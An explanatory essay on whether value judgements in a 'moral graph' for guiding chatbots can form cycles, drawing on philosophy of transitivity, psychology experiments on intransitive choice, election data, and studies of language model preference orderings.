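The economist and philosopher John Broome thinks "better than" is transitive because of what the words mean. It is the comparative of "good", as "taller than" is of "tall", and comparatives are transitive. If someone told you that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Carl and Carl is taller than Ann, you would conclude that the speaker had measured badly or didn't know what "taller" means, rather than that heights can form a cycle.

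Temkin can answer that Ann's height doesn't depend on whom she is compared with, while the goodness of the extended world may depend on what it is compared with. Broome could then say that Temkin is describing some relation other than betterness. That may be right, but it doesn't help a designer much, because the participants have already answered the question, and deciding what "wiser" means won't change their answers.

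Broome also explains how an apparent cycle can arise. He imagines Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But when the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, Maurice goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences look cyclic until we distinguish staying at home after turning down Rome from staying at home after turning down mountaineering. He prefers the first to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to the second.

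Without some limit, this trick works on any preferences. We could always say that A-when-compared-with-B is a different thing from A-when-compared-with-C, and transitivity would then rule out nothing. Broome limits the trick by counting two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. Cowardice is such a difference, but the mere fact that Rome was on offer is not.

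Broome uses this limit against a popular view of rationality. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he describes a moderate Humean as someone who thinks that no preference is irrational by itself, though some combinations are. To say which combinations are irrational, she needs to know which outcomes are the same. Broome's test for this requires her to call some preferences irrational by themselves, such as one between two identical evenings at home, which contradicts her view. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) replies that the moderate view survives, because standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem includes everything relevant to the person deciding.

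### Making a cyclic person pay

The classic argument against cyclic preferences, which philosophers call the money pump, is that they can cost you money. Suppose the adviser holds A and would pay a dollar to swap any value for one she thinks wiser. A trader offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She accepts each time and ends up with A again and three dollars less.

Critics point out that she could look ahead. If she reaches the last offer, she will take it and end up with A, so at the second offer she is really choosing between keeping C and going back to A. She prefers C, so she declines the second offer. Knowing this, she accepts the first offer, pays one dollar and ends with a value she judges wiser than the one she had.

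Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that a more persistent trader can still exploit her. Suppose the trader makes three offers whatever she does, each time proposing the value she prefers to the one she holds. She will accept the last offer. Working backwards, she finds that refusing the first offer would leave her with B, while accepting it would leave her with A. She prefers A to B, so she accepts and knowingly pays all three dollars.

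A critic can still say that she should treat the whole series of offers as one decision, make a plan and stick to it. The pump also shows that someone who acts on cyclic judgements can lose money. That is a good reason not to follow them one at a time, but it doesn't follow that the judgements are false.

Similarly, a chatbot that followed the arrows could, over a long conversation, move its user from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, and describe each move as a step towards wisdom. Every arrow might be correct, but the user would have wasted her time because she would end up where she started.

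### Values on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a way to keep "better than" transitive without ranking everything. She says two things can be on a par, a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. For example, many people would say that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was the greater artist. If the two were exactly equal, a very slightly better Mozart would be greater than Michelangelo, but this doesn't seem to follow. They can still be compared, since both were greater than some hopeless amateur. Yeoh (2025), in *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, treats parity and Temkin's arguments as two reasons to doubt that every possible future fits on one scale.

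Parity isn't transitive. The ordinary Mozart and the slightly better one are both on a par with Michelangelo, but not with each other, because one is better. "Better than" still contains no cycle. Someone who believes in parity will therefore suspect that A, B and C are on a par, and that the arrows between them came from people who felt they ought to pick one. If each of the three answers is a coin toss, they form a cycle one time in four.

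Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, gives a related response to Temkin and Rachels. He thinks giving up transitivity would probably make us sceptical about practical reasoning in general, so we should look for alternatives first. He suggests that a rational person may find some options incommensurate, meaning that no common measure ranks them, and may then reasonably keep the one she has. She would be hard to money-pump, because she wouldn't pay to swap A for C.

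The published study let participants answer "not sure". But that answer can mean that the two values are on a par, that the participant doesn't know which is wiser, or that the story was confusing, and only the first is a finding about the values.

### Whether "wiser" is transitive

These arguments are about "better", but a moral graph uses a narrower term, "wiser". The study calls a new value wiser than an old one if it leaves a person with no need to choose by the old one in a given context. Whether this relation is transitive depends on how strictly we read "no need".

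On a strict reading, value B is wiser than value A if B addresses every concern that A addresses and at least one more. If C is wiser than B in the same sense, C also addresses everything A does and more, so the relation is transitive, like set inclusion. A cycle is impossible because the set of concerns grows at every step and can't return to its original size. If participants had this reading in mind, a cycle in one person's answers could only be an error.

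On a looser reading, the wiser value only has to be a good enough replacement for the previous one. Suppose that means keeping at least 90% of what the previous value did for the original concerns. Two steps may then keep only 81%, and seven may keep less than half. The eighth value in the chain may therefore not be a good enough replacement for the first, so the relation isn't transitive. A cycle would also require people to compare the eighth value with the first and judge the first wiser, which they might do if they noticed what had been lost.

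The definition can be read either way. "No longer need" sounds strict, but a value can also be wiser because it balanced the old one "adequately" with others, and "adequately" suggests a threshold.

Another problem with "need" is that what a person needs depends on what else she is doing. In the study's story, a student no longer needs discipline because curiosity gets the reading done. Suppose she later learns to look after her rest, and this gives her what she had sought in those long nights of astronomy, so she no longer needs curiosity. Now nothing gets the reading done, and she may need discipline again, because curiosity made it unnecessary only while she still chose by curiosity. The two steps would combine into a step from discipline to rest if looking after her rest also got the reading done, but the definition doesn't require that.

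The strict reading is therefore better for a method that passes support along chains. It would also produce far fewer edges, since few values do everything another value does. Nobody knows which reading the participants used.

### Taking the circle apart

A designer who thinks the criteria shifted can go back and ask better questions. Klingefjord and colleagues have several ways to do this, all of which they use to prevent conflicts.

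Context is the most obvious thing that can shift between judgements. Perhaps people who judged C wiser than A were thinking of someone in a panic, those who judged B wiser than C were thinking of someone with nobody to talk to, and those who judged A wiser than B were thinking of someone calm who has to make a decision. If the graph labels each arrow with its context, no single context contains a cycle. A chatbot can also use these labels when the context changes during a conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for advice on a tough question and then starts to panic, at which point a different value may apply.

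The drawback is that each context now has only one arrow. For someone in a panic, the graph ranks C above A but contains nothing about B. To fill the gaps, the designer must ask about all three pairs in each of the three contexts, which takes nine questions instead of three. The published study averaged at most 15 answers per edge, so spreading the same answers over nine edges instead of three would leave at most about five for each.

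Some conflicts go away when people replace slogans with the values behind them. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast the slogan "pro-choice" with the rule of following a religious leader's word, and a chatbot can't obey both when they conflict. Participants who started near these positions gave criteria that are much easier to combine. For example, a good adviser could encourage a person to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and in the same conversation help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.

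This can go too far. The participant who called abortion murder ended with a card about religious adherence, and a value called "Faith-anchored personal growth" came out wiser than hers in the graph. Under that value, the chatbot considers the user's relationship with her own faith and conscience. Neither card covers whether abortion is wrong, which was the participant's whole point at the start. The interview may have found what she really cared about, or it may have changed the subject. If it changed the subject, a graph can be free of cycles because the process removed the disagreement before anyone voted.

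Participants may also find a further value, E, that balances A, B and C. If they judge E wiser than each of the three, the cycle remains in the graph but matters less, because E alone now forms the top set. This works only if E's card is specific enough to guide a chatbot when A and C call for different responses. Everyone might accept a card that says "consider everything that matters", but it would give the chatbot no useful guidance. Klingefjord and colleagues warn against values that bridge differences by being "nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid".

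### Letting people say they are undecided

The simplest repair is to stop requiring people to give a direction when they don't have one. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study what goes wrong when surveys force people to choose. In their model, a person has several priorities, each with a weight and its own consistent ranking of the options. She adds up the evidence for each of two options separately. If there is little evidence for either, she is indifferent, as she might be about whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If there is a lot for both and the totals are close, she is conflicted, as she might be about saving her mother or 1,000 strangers.

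The adviser's three criteria fit this model, using the scores from the earlier table:

| Pair | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Gap as a share of all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.325 | 0.350 | 4% |
| B or C | 0.375 | 0.250 | 20% |
| C or A | 0.300 | 0.400 | 14% |

Suppose she needs a gap of at least 25% to feel decided, a threshold that Flanigan and Si use in some of their simulations. She is then conflicted about all three pairs, and an accurate record of her views would have no arrows between A, B and C. If a survey makes her choose and she tosses a coin for each pair, her answers may form a cycle. If she instead decides by freedom, the criterion she gives the most weight, her answers produce the consistent ranking A, B, C, which hides the conflict. So an absence of cycles doesn't show that people found the choices easy.

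Real people seem to feel this kind of conflict. In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 20 people each talked through three choices between kidney patients. Flanigan and Si checked the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or discomfort with choosing. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eighteen of the 20 showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs on at least two choices.

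In their first simulation, a program estimated how 40 artificial people weighed five features of candidates for a scarce resource. It treated every answer as decisive, apart from random noise. When the artificial people were undecided, some tossed a coin, some followed their top priority and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. The program's estimates of the weights were off by between 14% and 24% of the maximum possible error. On average, its decisions lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the benefit at stake. Its worst decisions lost 17% for people who followed their top priority, 21% for the coin-tossers and 39% for those who favoured people like themselves.

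The second simulation let people report that they were undecided. With a moderate amount of indecision, the program's error fell below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 2 after about 25 questions, and to 0.014 after 100. A program that received ideal forced answers, with no distortion, still had an error of 0.16, and one that discarded undecided answers had an error of 0.34. An undecided answer is useful because it shows that the two sides are nearly balanced, which narrows down the weights a good deal. Having people specify whether they were conflicted or indifferent made almost no difference, so a survey would need only one extra button, for "undecided".

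The advantage disappeared when the artificial people were undecided about nearly everything. Flanigan and Si also concede that real people might press the button to avoid thinking, and that the gain may be smaller if the program doesn't choose its questions carefully. A moral graph would need a further step, because the simulations estimate one person's weights and don't combine people. The simulations also don't measure cycles, and because each artificial person's judgements were based on a consistent weighted total, they can't show how often cycles would disappear if people could decline to answer.

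Another part of their paper comes closer to Temkin's idea. Some priorities concern a whole policy and make no sense for a single case. Suppose you have two parcels to give to two people and you want each person to get one. Who should get the first parcel depends on who will get the second. Flanigan and Si prove that in cases like this the evidence on both sides cancels exactly, so no number of survey questions about one case at a time can detect the priority. If you care 99% about equality and 1% about your family, your answers will reveal only the 1%, and a policy based on them would give your relative both parcels.

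When the two sides don't cancel exactly, such priorities can distort the answers and, as Flanigan and Si note, even make them cyclic. A participant in a moral graph might care that a chatbot treats similar people alike. A story about one person's change of heart gives her no good way to express this, so her answers may look inconsistent.

### Explaining a cycle or defining it away

Anyone can remove a cycle by inventing contexts. If every edge gets its own context, the graph can't contain a cycle, whatever people think. This is a practical worry because a language model writes the context labels and could easily produce a plausible one for each edge in a cycle. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* concludes that decision theory provides no basis for judging whether a description of a problem is legitimate, so the designer can't use it to decide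 which labels to accept.

Broome's limit is a good starting point. The difference between two contexts should be a reason to judge the values differently, and people should be able to see that reason without knowing about the cycle. For example, someone's panic is a reason to care more about calming them down, but the fact that A is being compared with C is not a reason to judge either value differently.

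The split should also predict new judgements. The designer can write down the contexts and check that people who haven't seen the votes sort new conversations into them in the same way. Other participants can then judge all three pairs within each context. If an order appears in each one, and the orders differ in the expected way, shifting contexts explain the original cycle. If people in a panic context still judge C wiser than A, B wiser than C and A wiser than B, the label doesn't explain the cycle.

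Even a good split can't help if Temkin is right about the values in question. A chatbot can notice that a user is panicking, because panic is part of the user's situation. But on Temkin's view, the relevant considerations can change with the pair of values being compared, even when the situation stays the same. A chatbot choosing among A, B and C isn't facing any one of those pairs, so it could know that all three arrows are correct and still not know which value to use, unless someone asks participants to judge the three together.

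## Whether observed cycles are noise or structure

A designer who finds a cycle can test whether it is noise by collecting more answers to the same questions. If the cycle depended on who happened to answer, it will usually disappear as more answers come in, and at least one of its edges was probably close to a tie. If people disagree, or if their criteria shift from pair to pair, more answers will confirm the cycle, and every edge in it can have a wide margin. In the earlier examples, extra judges make a cycle rarer when there is one true order, and more certain in a population like the 100 people.

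Adding up the support for a cycle's edges can sometimes separate disagreement from shifting criteria, which repetition can't do. Someone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two edges of a three-edge cycle. If the same people judge all three pairs and each of them is consistent, total support for the three edges can't exceed 200%. The 100 people are exactly at this limit (65 + 75 + 60). If 80% backed each edge, the total would be 240%, and at least 40% of the people would have to back all three edges. A total within the limit doesn't show that people are consistent, because a group can produce the same votes as the 100 people even when most of its members contradict themselves.

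Psychologists run the same kind of test on individuals. They ask one person the same questions many times and treat the answers like votes.

### One person asked twenty times

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, claimed that he could produce cycles predictably. He used five gambles, which later researchers updated to 2007 prices:

| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
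|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $28.00 | $26.60 | $25.20 | $23.80 | $22.40 |
| Average winnings | $8.17 | $8.87 | $9.45 | $9.92 | $10.27 |

Neighbouring gambles have nearly the same chance of winning, so Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference and pick the bigger prize. They would choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the chances for a and e differ noticeably, so the same people would choose e over a. The argument about torture and the hangnail has the same structure, but the stakes here are small enough to test.

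Tversky gave 18 students a short pretest and kept the eight whose answers showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they judged each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. He tested for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a person chooses X over Y at least half the time and Y over Z at least half the time, they also choose X over Z at least half the time. A person who breaks this rule has a majority cycle in their answers. Tversky calculated that five of the eight broke it by more than chance would explain.

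Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's significance test in 1985, and only one of the five violations remained significant after they corrected it. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction. More accurate methods have since put the number of significant violations at three.

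Regenwetter and colleagues also object that a majority cycle in one person's answers needn't come from a cyclic preference. They imagine a doctoral student who keeps offering his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. The student doubts her rationality, but she always picks the nearer place, and she teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building each day. Her ranking is consistent on each day, and together the three rankings form Condorcet's paradox.

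Another student's adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His answers contain no majority cycle, but he can't be choosing by distance, because then he would pick the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time, wherever he was teaching.

Regenwetter and colleagues turn this into a test. Their mixture model assumes that a person has a consistent ranking each time they answer, though the ranking may change between answers. If P(X, Y) is the probability of choosing X over Y, the model requires that for any three options

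P(X, Y) + P(Y, Z) − P(X, Z) ≤ 1.

This is the 200% limit in another form. The first adviser's answers add up to exactly 1, which the model allows, and the second adviser's add up to 1.1. With five or fewer options, this limit is the model's only restriction on forced choices.

Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded the limit somewhere, but only one clearly did so by more than chance would explain. Another was borderline (p = 0.05). Since Tversky had picked these eight for their cyclic answers, this is weak evidence for cyclic preferences.

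They then ran a new experiment with 18 undergraduates and no pretest. It used Tversky's gambles, a second set with equal average winnings, and a third set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each person judged every pair 20 times, which produced 54 sets of answers. Only two of these, both from the same person, exceeded the limit significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. The test detected 77% of simulated participants whose choice probabilities broke the limit in randomly chosen ways, so it wasn't especially weak. A person who follows Tversky's rule only some of the time may be harder to detect.

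The experiment also shows that counting cycles in single answers reveals little. Five gambles contain ten sets of three, so 20 rounds of answers contain 200 such sets, and someone who tossed a coin for every answer would average 50 cycles. One person's answers formed 55 cycles and still fitted the mixture model, while the person who broke the limit had only 29 cycles with one set of gambles and 46 with another. In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) similarly object that *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain study by Kalenscher and colleagues, scored people on an "index of intransitivity" without a model of how they chose.

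People's preferences can be very unstable without being cyclic. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) applied the same limit to people with damage to a part of the brain involved in valuing options. Each person chose 15 times between each pair of five items. The damage made their preferences less stable but not intransitive.

### The minority who may really be cyclic

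These results don't rule out cyclic preferences, because a test can fail to reject the mixture model even if the model predicts people's answers poorly. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, with 116 people in total. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another, to compare the mixture model with an unrestricted model that allows any pattern of choices.

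This changes the conclusion for some of Tversky's participants. One had a p-value of 0.34 under the mixture model, which is no reason to reject it, but the unrestricted model predicted that participant's answers about ten times better. Six of the eight participants gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity, and three gave strong evidence against the mixture model. Ranyard and colleagues also summarise earlier Bayesian analyses of the five studies, in which about a quarter of all participants gave strong evidence against the mixture model.

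They also tested two models of how cycles can arise. In one, as Tversky had suggested, a person ignores differences in the chance of winning that are below some threshold. In the other, the person weighs the difference in chance against the difference in prize, but not in proportion to their size, so a large gap can count for more than the small gaps that make it up combined. The weighing model, with settings that imply a cycle or a breach of the mixture limit, was clearly better than the threshold model for about a fifth of all participants.

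The best evidence against noise is that some of these patterns are predictable, which cycles caused by random slips wouldn't be. Ranyard and colleagues used a pretest, or a separate set of answers, to predict which people would show a majority cycle in the main data. For two thirds of those predicted to show one, a model that implies such a cycle fit best.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, made cycles even easier to produce by designing lotteries for the purpose. The trick is easy to see with three lotteries that each have three equally likely payoffs:

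- X pays $2, $4 or $9
- Y pays $1, $6 or $8
- Z pays $3, $5 or $7

Lotteries X, Y and Z all pay $5 on average. But X pays more than Y in five of the nine possible combinations of payoffs, Y does the same against Z, and Z against X. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X every time, even if their mood never changes and they make no arithmetic mistakes. Butler and Pogrebna used lotteries inspired by this paradox and found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preference, even after considering explanations that combine consistent preferences with random variation.

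When people choose between gambles, an apparent cycle in one person's answers usually has an ordinary explanation. But a minority of people probably do choose in cycles, and carefully chosen options can make that minority much larger. This matters for moral graphs because their software also selects which values to compare, and it pairs similar ones, as Tversky did with neighbouring gambles.

Choices between gambles are a poor stand-in for judgements about which value is wiser. Gambles differ in two stated numbers, while a values card lists several things to attend to and gives no weights. Answers to moral questions may be less stable than choices between gambles. Flanigan and Si cite work by Boerstler and colleagues (2024), among others, as evidence that people find pairwise comparisons difficult or answer them inconsistently. In the moral graph study, nobody judged the same story 20 times,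 so its data can't show whether an individual participant's judgements were cyclic, changeable or neither.

### How often elections produce a cycle

Elections are the main source of evidence about groups. In 2014 the political scientist Adrian Van Deemen collected 37 studies that covered 265 real elections, large and small, and found a majority cycle in 25 of them, or 9.4%. That is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election if it contains a cycle. Studies that go through a whole archive of votes mostly find far fewer, though one that includes small online polls finds more:

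| Data | Voters in each contest | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 883 three-candidate contests, taken from 84 elections run with ranked ballots | 350 to 1,957 | 0.7% |
| Three-candidate contests based on ratings in American election surveys, 1970–2004 | 759 to 2,521 | 0.4% |
| Online polls on non-political questions | at least 10 | 17% |
| The same polls | at least 100 | 2.1% |
| The same polls | at least 300 | 1.2% |

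The first two rows are directly comparable with the figure for random rankings, since they also concern three options. Random rankings with many voters would produce a cycle 8.8% of the time, about 12 times as often as the ranked ballots did. The online polls varied in their number of options, so their percentages aren't comparable with the others.

Cycles also become rarer as more people vote, as we would expect if they were noise. If the polls had come from populations with real majority cycles, larger votes would have revealed them more reliably. The comparison is imperfect, because polls that attract 300 people may involve different sorts of questions from those that attract ten. But Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann, who analysed the 883 contests, found much the same pattern in theory. Of the 12 voting models they tried, the one closest to the real ballots represents voters and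 candidates as points in space, with each voter preferring nearer candidates. It predicts a cycle 5% of the time with 100 voters, 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000.

When cycles appear in large elections, the margins tend to be narrow. A database of 189 American ranked-ballot elections from 2004 to 2022 contains only one cycle, in a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council, and its margins were narrow. Another appeared in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, where one of the three majorities was 11,370 to 11,322. If 25 voters in that majority had preferred the other candidate, there would have been no cycle.

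Small bodies such as parliaments seem to produce cycles somewhat more often. The political scientist William Riker argued that a cycle lay behind the US House of Representatives' 1846 votes on the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in territory taken from Mexico. He had to reconstruct the members' preferences, so the evidence is less certain than a count of ballots. But the case resembles the three districts dividing $90 million, because several blocs with strong interests faced a few options.

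Two differences from elections should make cycles more common among values. Candidates often line up from left to right, and Black's result means that majorities don't cycle when voters judge candidates by their position on that line alone. Values have no equivalent of parties to arrange them on a line. A voter also ranks all the candidates on one ballot, whereas the edges of a moral graph come from different people. On the other hand, people who disagree bitterly about candidates may agree about what a good adviser would notice. If participants really do share an understanding of wisdom, their judgements about values should cycle less than their votes on candidates.

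The number of judges also matters. The published moral graph averaged at most 15 answers per edge, so the low cycle rates in elections with hundreds of voters are weak evidence about it. The small online polls are closer in size and had cycles much more often, but they differ from the moral graph in that their voters ranked every option.

### Language models asked the same question many times

A language model can answer one question hundreds of times without remembering its earlier answers, which makes it much easier to test than a person. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models small enough for researchers to run themselves (7 to 35 billion parameters). The models compared jokes by how funny they are, US cities by population, and radioactive isotopes by half-life. In a fourth task, taken from a large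 online experiment on self-driving cars called the Moral Machine, they chose which of two people a runaway car should hit.

Each task had 50 items, and every model judged all 1,225 pairs repeatedly. Chawla and colleagues used four wordings of each question, presented the items in both orders and labelled them with random letters. Models often favour whichever answer comes first or has a particular label, and this design let the researchers check whether such biases caused the inconsistencies.

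If the observed cycles are only noise, a single ranking with random noise should be able to explain the answers. In models of this kind, such as Bradley–Terry, each item has a score, and every judgement adds independent noise to the two scores being compared. If X scores above Y and Y above Z, then X and Z are the furthest apart and should be the easiest to tell apart. So if X beats Y 70% of the time and Y beats Z 80% of the time, X must beat Z at least 80% of the time. This requirement is called strong stochastic transitivity.

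Strong stochastic transitivity is a demanding requirement, and a moral graph can violate it without containing a majority cycle. Suppose a graph contains two versions of one card, one slightly better worded. People always prefer the better version to the other, but they split evenly between either version and a rival card. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the better version to beat the rival every time. It wins only half the time, yet the majorities don't form a cycle. Every majority cycle violates strong stochastic transitivity, but many violations, like this one, are much milder than a cycle.

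Chawla and colleagues ordered the items by average win rate, took every set of three in that order, and measured how far the win rate of the first over the third fell short. They compared the average shortfall with simulated data in which the chance of winning depended only on the gap between two items' average win rates. In nearly every case, the real shortfall was too large for one noisy ranking to explain. This held when they looked at one wording and one presentation order at a time.

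Some of these violations were very small. Under the fixed wordings and orders, the extra shortfall was typically about 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, but about 9 points for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine. With so many repeated answers, a test can detect inconsistencies too small to notice in practice.

The average shortfall can also miss a cycle. In the 100-person example, the average win rates rank the values B, A, C, D. B beats C with 75%, which is more than B gets against A (35%) or A gets against C (40%), so there is no shortfall, even though the majorities form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues also report a second measure, which compares the probabilities around each set of three and would pick this up. They describe one clear cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B, a model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman,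 but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

Xu and colleagues (2025), cited by Chawla and colleagues, found similar behaviour when language models judged the quality of answers. The judgements were intransitive, so the ranking of the systems under test depended on which system the others were compared with. Chawla and colleagues go further and try to explain where the inconsistency comes from.

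### Several orderings in one model

Their explanation is that a language model behaves like a group of voters. It learned from text by millions of people with incompatible values, so it may answer according to different rankings on different occasions. They claim only that the model's answers look as if they came from several rankings, and don't claim to have found those rankings inside it.

The statistical model they fit allows up to five orderings. For each comparison, it works as follows:

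1. Pick one of the orderings at random, according to their weights.
2. With some probability, which can differ between orderings, ignore the ordering and toss a coin.
3. Otherwise, choose between the two items by their Bradley–Terry scores in that ordering.

The 100 people are a simple case, with three orderings weighted 40%, 35% and 25%. If every choice follows its ordering, the model reproduces their votes of 65%, 75% and 60% round the cycle. If a fifth of the answers are coin tosses instead, the votes become 62%, 70% and 58%. Every margin shrinks by a fifth but the cycle remains, so noise and structure can be present together.

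To test this, Chawla and colleagues hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the statistical model to the rest and predicted the hidden answers, then repeated this for the other fifths. In most cases, the model predicted the hidden answers at least as well with several orderings as with one. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities. Because the model wasn't fitted to the hidden pairs, extra flexibility alone shouldn't produce the gains.

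The number of orderings varied a good deal. The table gives an effective number, which counts an ordering with little weight as less than one:

| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
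| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| People | 2.6 | | | |

The asterisks mark fits that didn't converge properly. The figures near five need some caution because five was the maximum, and the method was less accurate on artificial data with five true orderings. The high figures for cities are also doubtful because several orderings predicted those answers little better than one did.

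One ordering was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, and these cases are the hardest to explain by several orderings. Gemma 4 needed only one ordering for the Moral Machine, but its answers still broke strong stochastic transitivity by more than independent noise would explain. If it doesn't have several orderings, the violations may come from noise that affects similar items together, though Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably distinguish such noise from several orderings. The model may instead compare different pairs by different criteria, as Temkin suggests people might. Chawla and colleagues mention comparison on several dimensions as an alternative but don't test it.

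The figure for people comes from human answers to the same Moral Machine dilemmas. The three orderings had weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, equivalent to about 2.6 equally weighted orderings. The equivalent number for the 100 people, whose weights are more even, is 2.9. The ordering with the most weight protects children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals. The second does almost the opposite, protecting doctors and executives. Chawla and colleagues give no simple description of the third.

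This is good evidence that averaging many people's moral judgements can hide disagreement, but it doesn't show that the majorities form a cycle. If 59% of people followed the largest ordering exactly, they would win every vote and the majority ranking would match theirs. If they followed it less exactly, only pairs that it places close together could go the other way. The method also assigns orderings to individual answers and doesn't track who gave them. The 59% may come from a stable group of people, or everyone may follow that ordering some of the time, like the adviser with her three classrooms. Separate chatbots for each group would make sense only if the groups are stable.

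The factual tasks show that errors can be structured. Cities have a correct order by population, so if a model needs several orderings to rank them, at least some must be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 puts Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st out of 50 in the ordering with the most weight. Asking the question another thousand times wouldn't remove these errors, because they aren't random.

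A cycle among values could persist through any number of votes, with a large margin on every edge, and still come from a mistake that voters share. There is no independent record to check the cycle against, but it can help to test an edge with a second story about the same two values. If the second story reverses the edge, at least one of the two stories was swaying people, which more votes on the original story would never have revealed.

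## What one small cycle shows about the published graph

Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle in their graph and ignored its edges when they worked out the winning values. They don't give the cycle's length, name its values or report how people voted on its edges. They also left some pairs of values without a recommendation, "about 4% of the time", but they don't explain what the 4% is a share of, or whether it includes the edges of the cycle.

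One cycle is a low number only if the graph could easily have contained more. That depends on how the Meaning Alignment Institute turned people's answers into edges, and its two accounts of this step differ.

### Two accounts of one trial

| | Report of October 2023 | Study of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 71 candidates with enough votes, 2 of them dropped for disputed direction | 100 in the final graph |
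| Possible answers | Wiser, less wise, unrelated or parallel, unsure | Yes, no, not sure |
| Test for an edge | No substantial minority for the opposite direction, and little spread in the answers | A majority agrees |
| Cycles | No edges where there would be loops | One small cycle, whose edges the aggregation ignored |

The edge counts don't match. If 71 candidates had enough votes and the institute dropped two, at most 69 edges remain, yet the study's graph has 100. Perhaps the institute later accepted edges with fewer votes. It may also have counted a pair of values once for each context in which people compared them, since an edge is defined as a context and two values. Repeated pairs would add edges without adding loops of three or more values.

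The statements about cycles are also hard to reconcile. The Meaning Alignment Institute explains in the October 2023 report that it doesn't create edges that would form cycles. This rule guarantees a graph without cycles even if people disagree about everything, so the only informative number is how many edges the institute left out because of it. The institute probably found one cycle among the candidate edges and then left those edges out, which would make both statements true.

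The cycle may have contained only two values instead of three. The report calls the two dropped edges "bidirectional", presumably because votes pointed both ways between the same values. If both edges joined the same two values, one in each direction, they formed a cycle of length two, which could be the "one small cycle" of the later study. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the 4%, since two edges out of 71 are 2.8%. But if it is right, the cycle has nothing to do with transitivity, which concerns at least three values.

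Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute had hoped that cycles would be rare and would expose power struggles. It proposed removing the edges around any cycle and erasing the related votes. However, when two opposing groups split the vote on a pair of values, the test for direction removes that edge before it can become part of a cycle, so no cycle exposes the struggle. The two disputed edges are a better place to look for a power struggle than the cycle, but the institute doesn't name the values on them either.

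### What the filters remove

The institute says there are three tests for an edge but describes only two, so the third may be the rule against loops. One of those two rejects an edge if a substantial minority thinks the opposite direction is right. The other uses entropy to measure how spread out the answers are. Entropy is zero if everyone gives the same answer and two bits if people split evenly among the four possible answers.

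Suppose 15 people judge a story. Nine think the narrator became wiser, one thinks the narrator became less wise, three see a parallel concern and two are unsure. The nine-to-one split makes the direction clear, but the entropy is about 1.6 bits, so the edge might fail the entropy cutoff. If 13 people think the narrator became wiser, one sees a parallel concern and one is unsure, the entropy is 0.7 bits. The report doesn't give the cutoffs and refers readers to the code.

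Both tests tend to remove edges on which people disagree, and cycles come mostly from those edges. Suppose that 60% of the population backs the right direction of each edge in a triangle, that 15 people vote on each edge, and that an edge needs at least 12 votes in one direction to pass. (The institute may have used a different cutoff.) Only 9% of such edges pass. Of those, 2% point the wrong way, compared with 21% if a bare majority were enough. All three edges of the triangle pass less than once in a thousand times. The filtered graph would have hardly any cycles, even though people agree no more than before.

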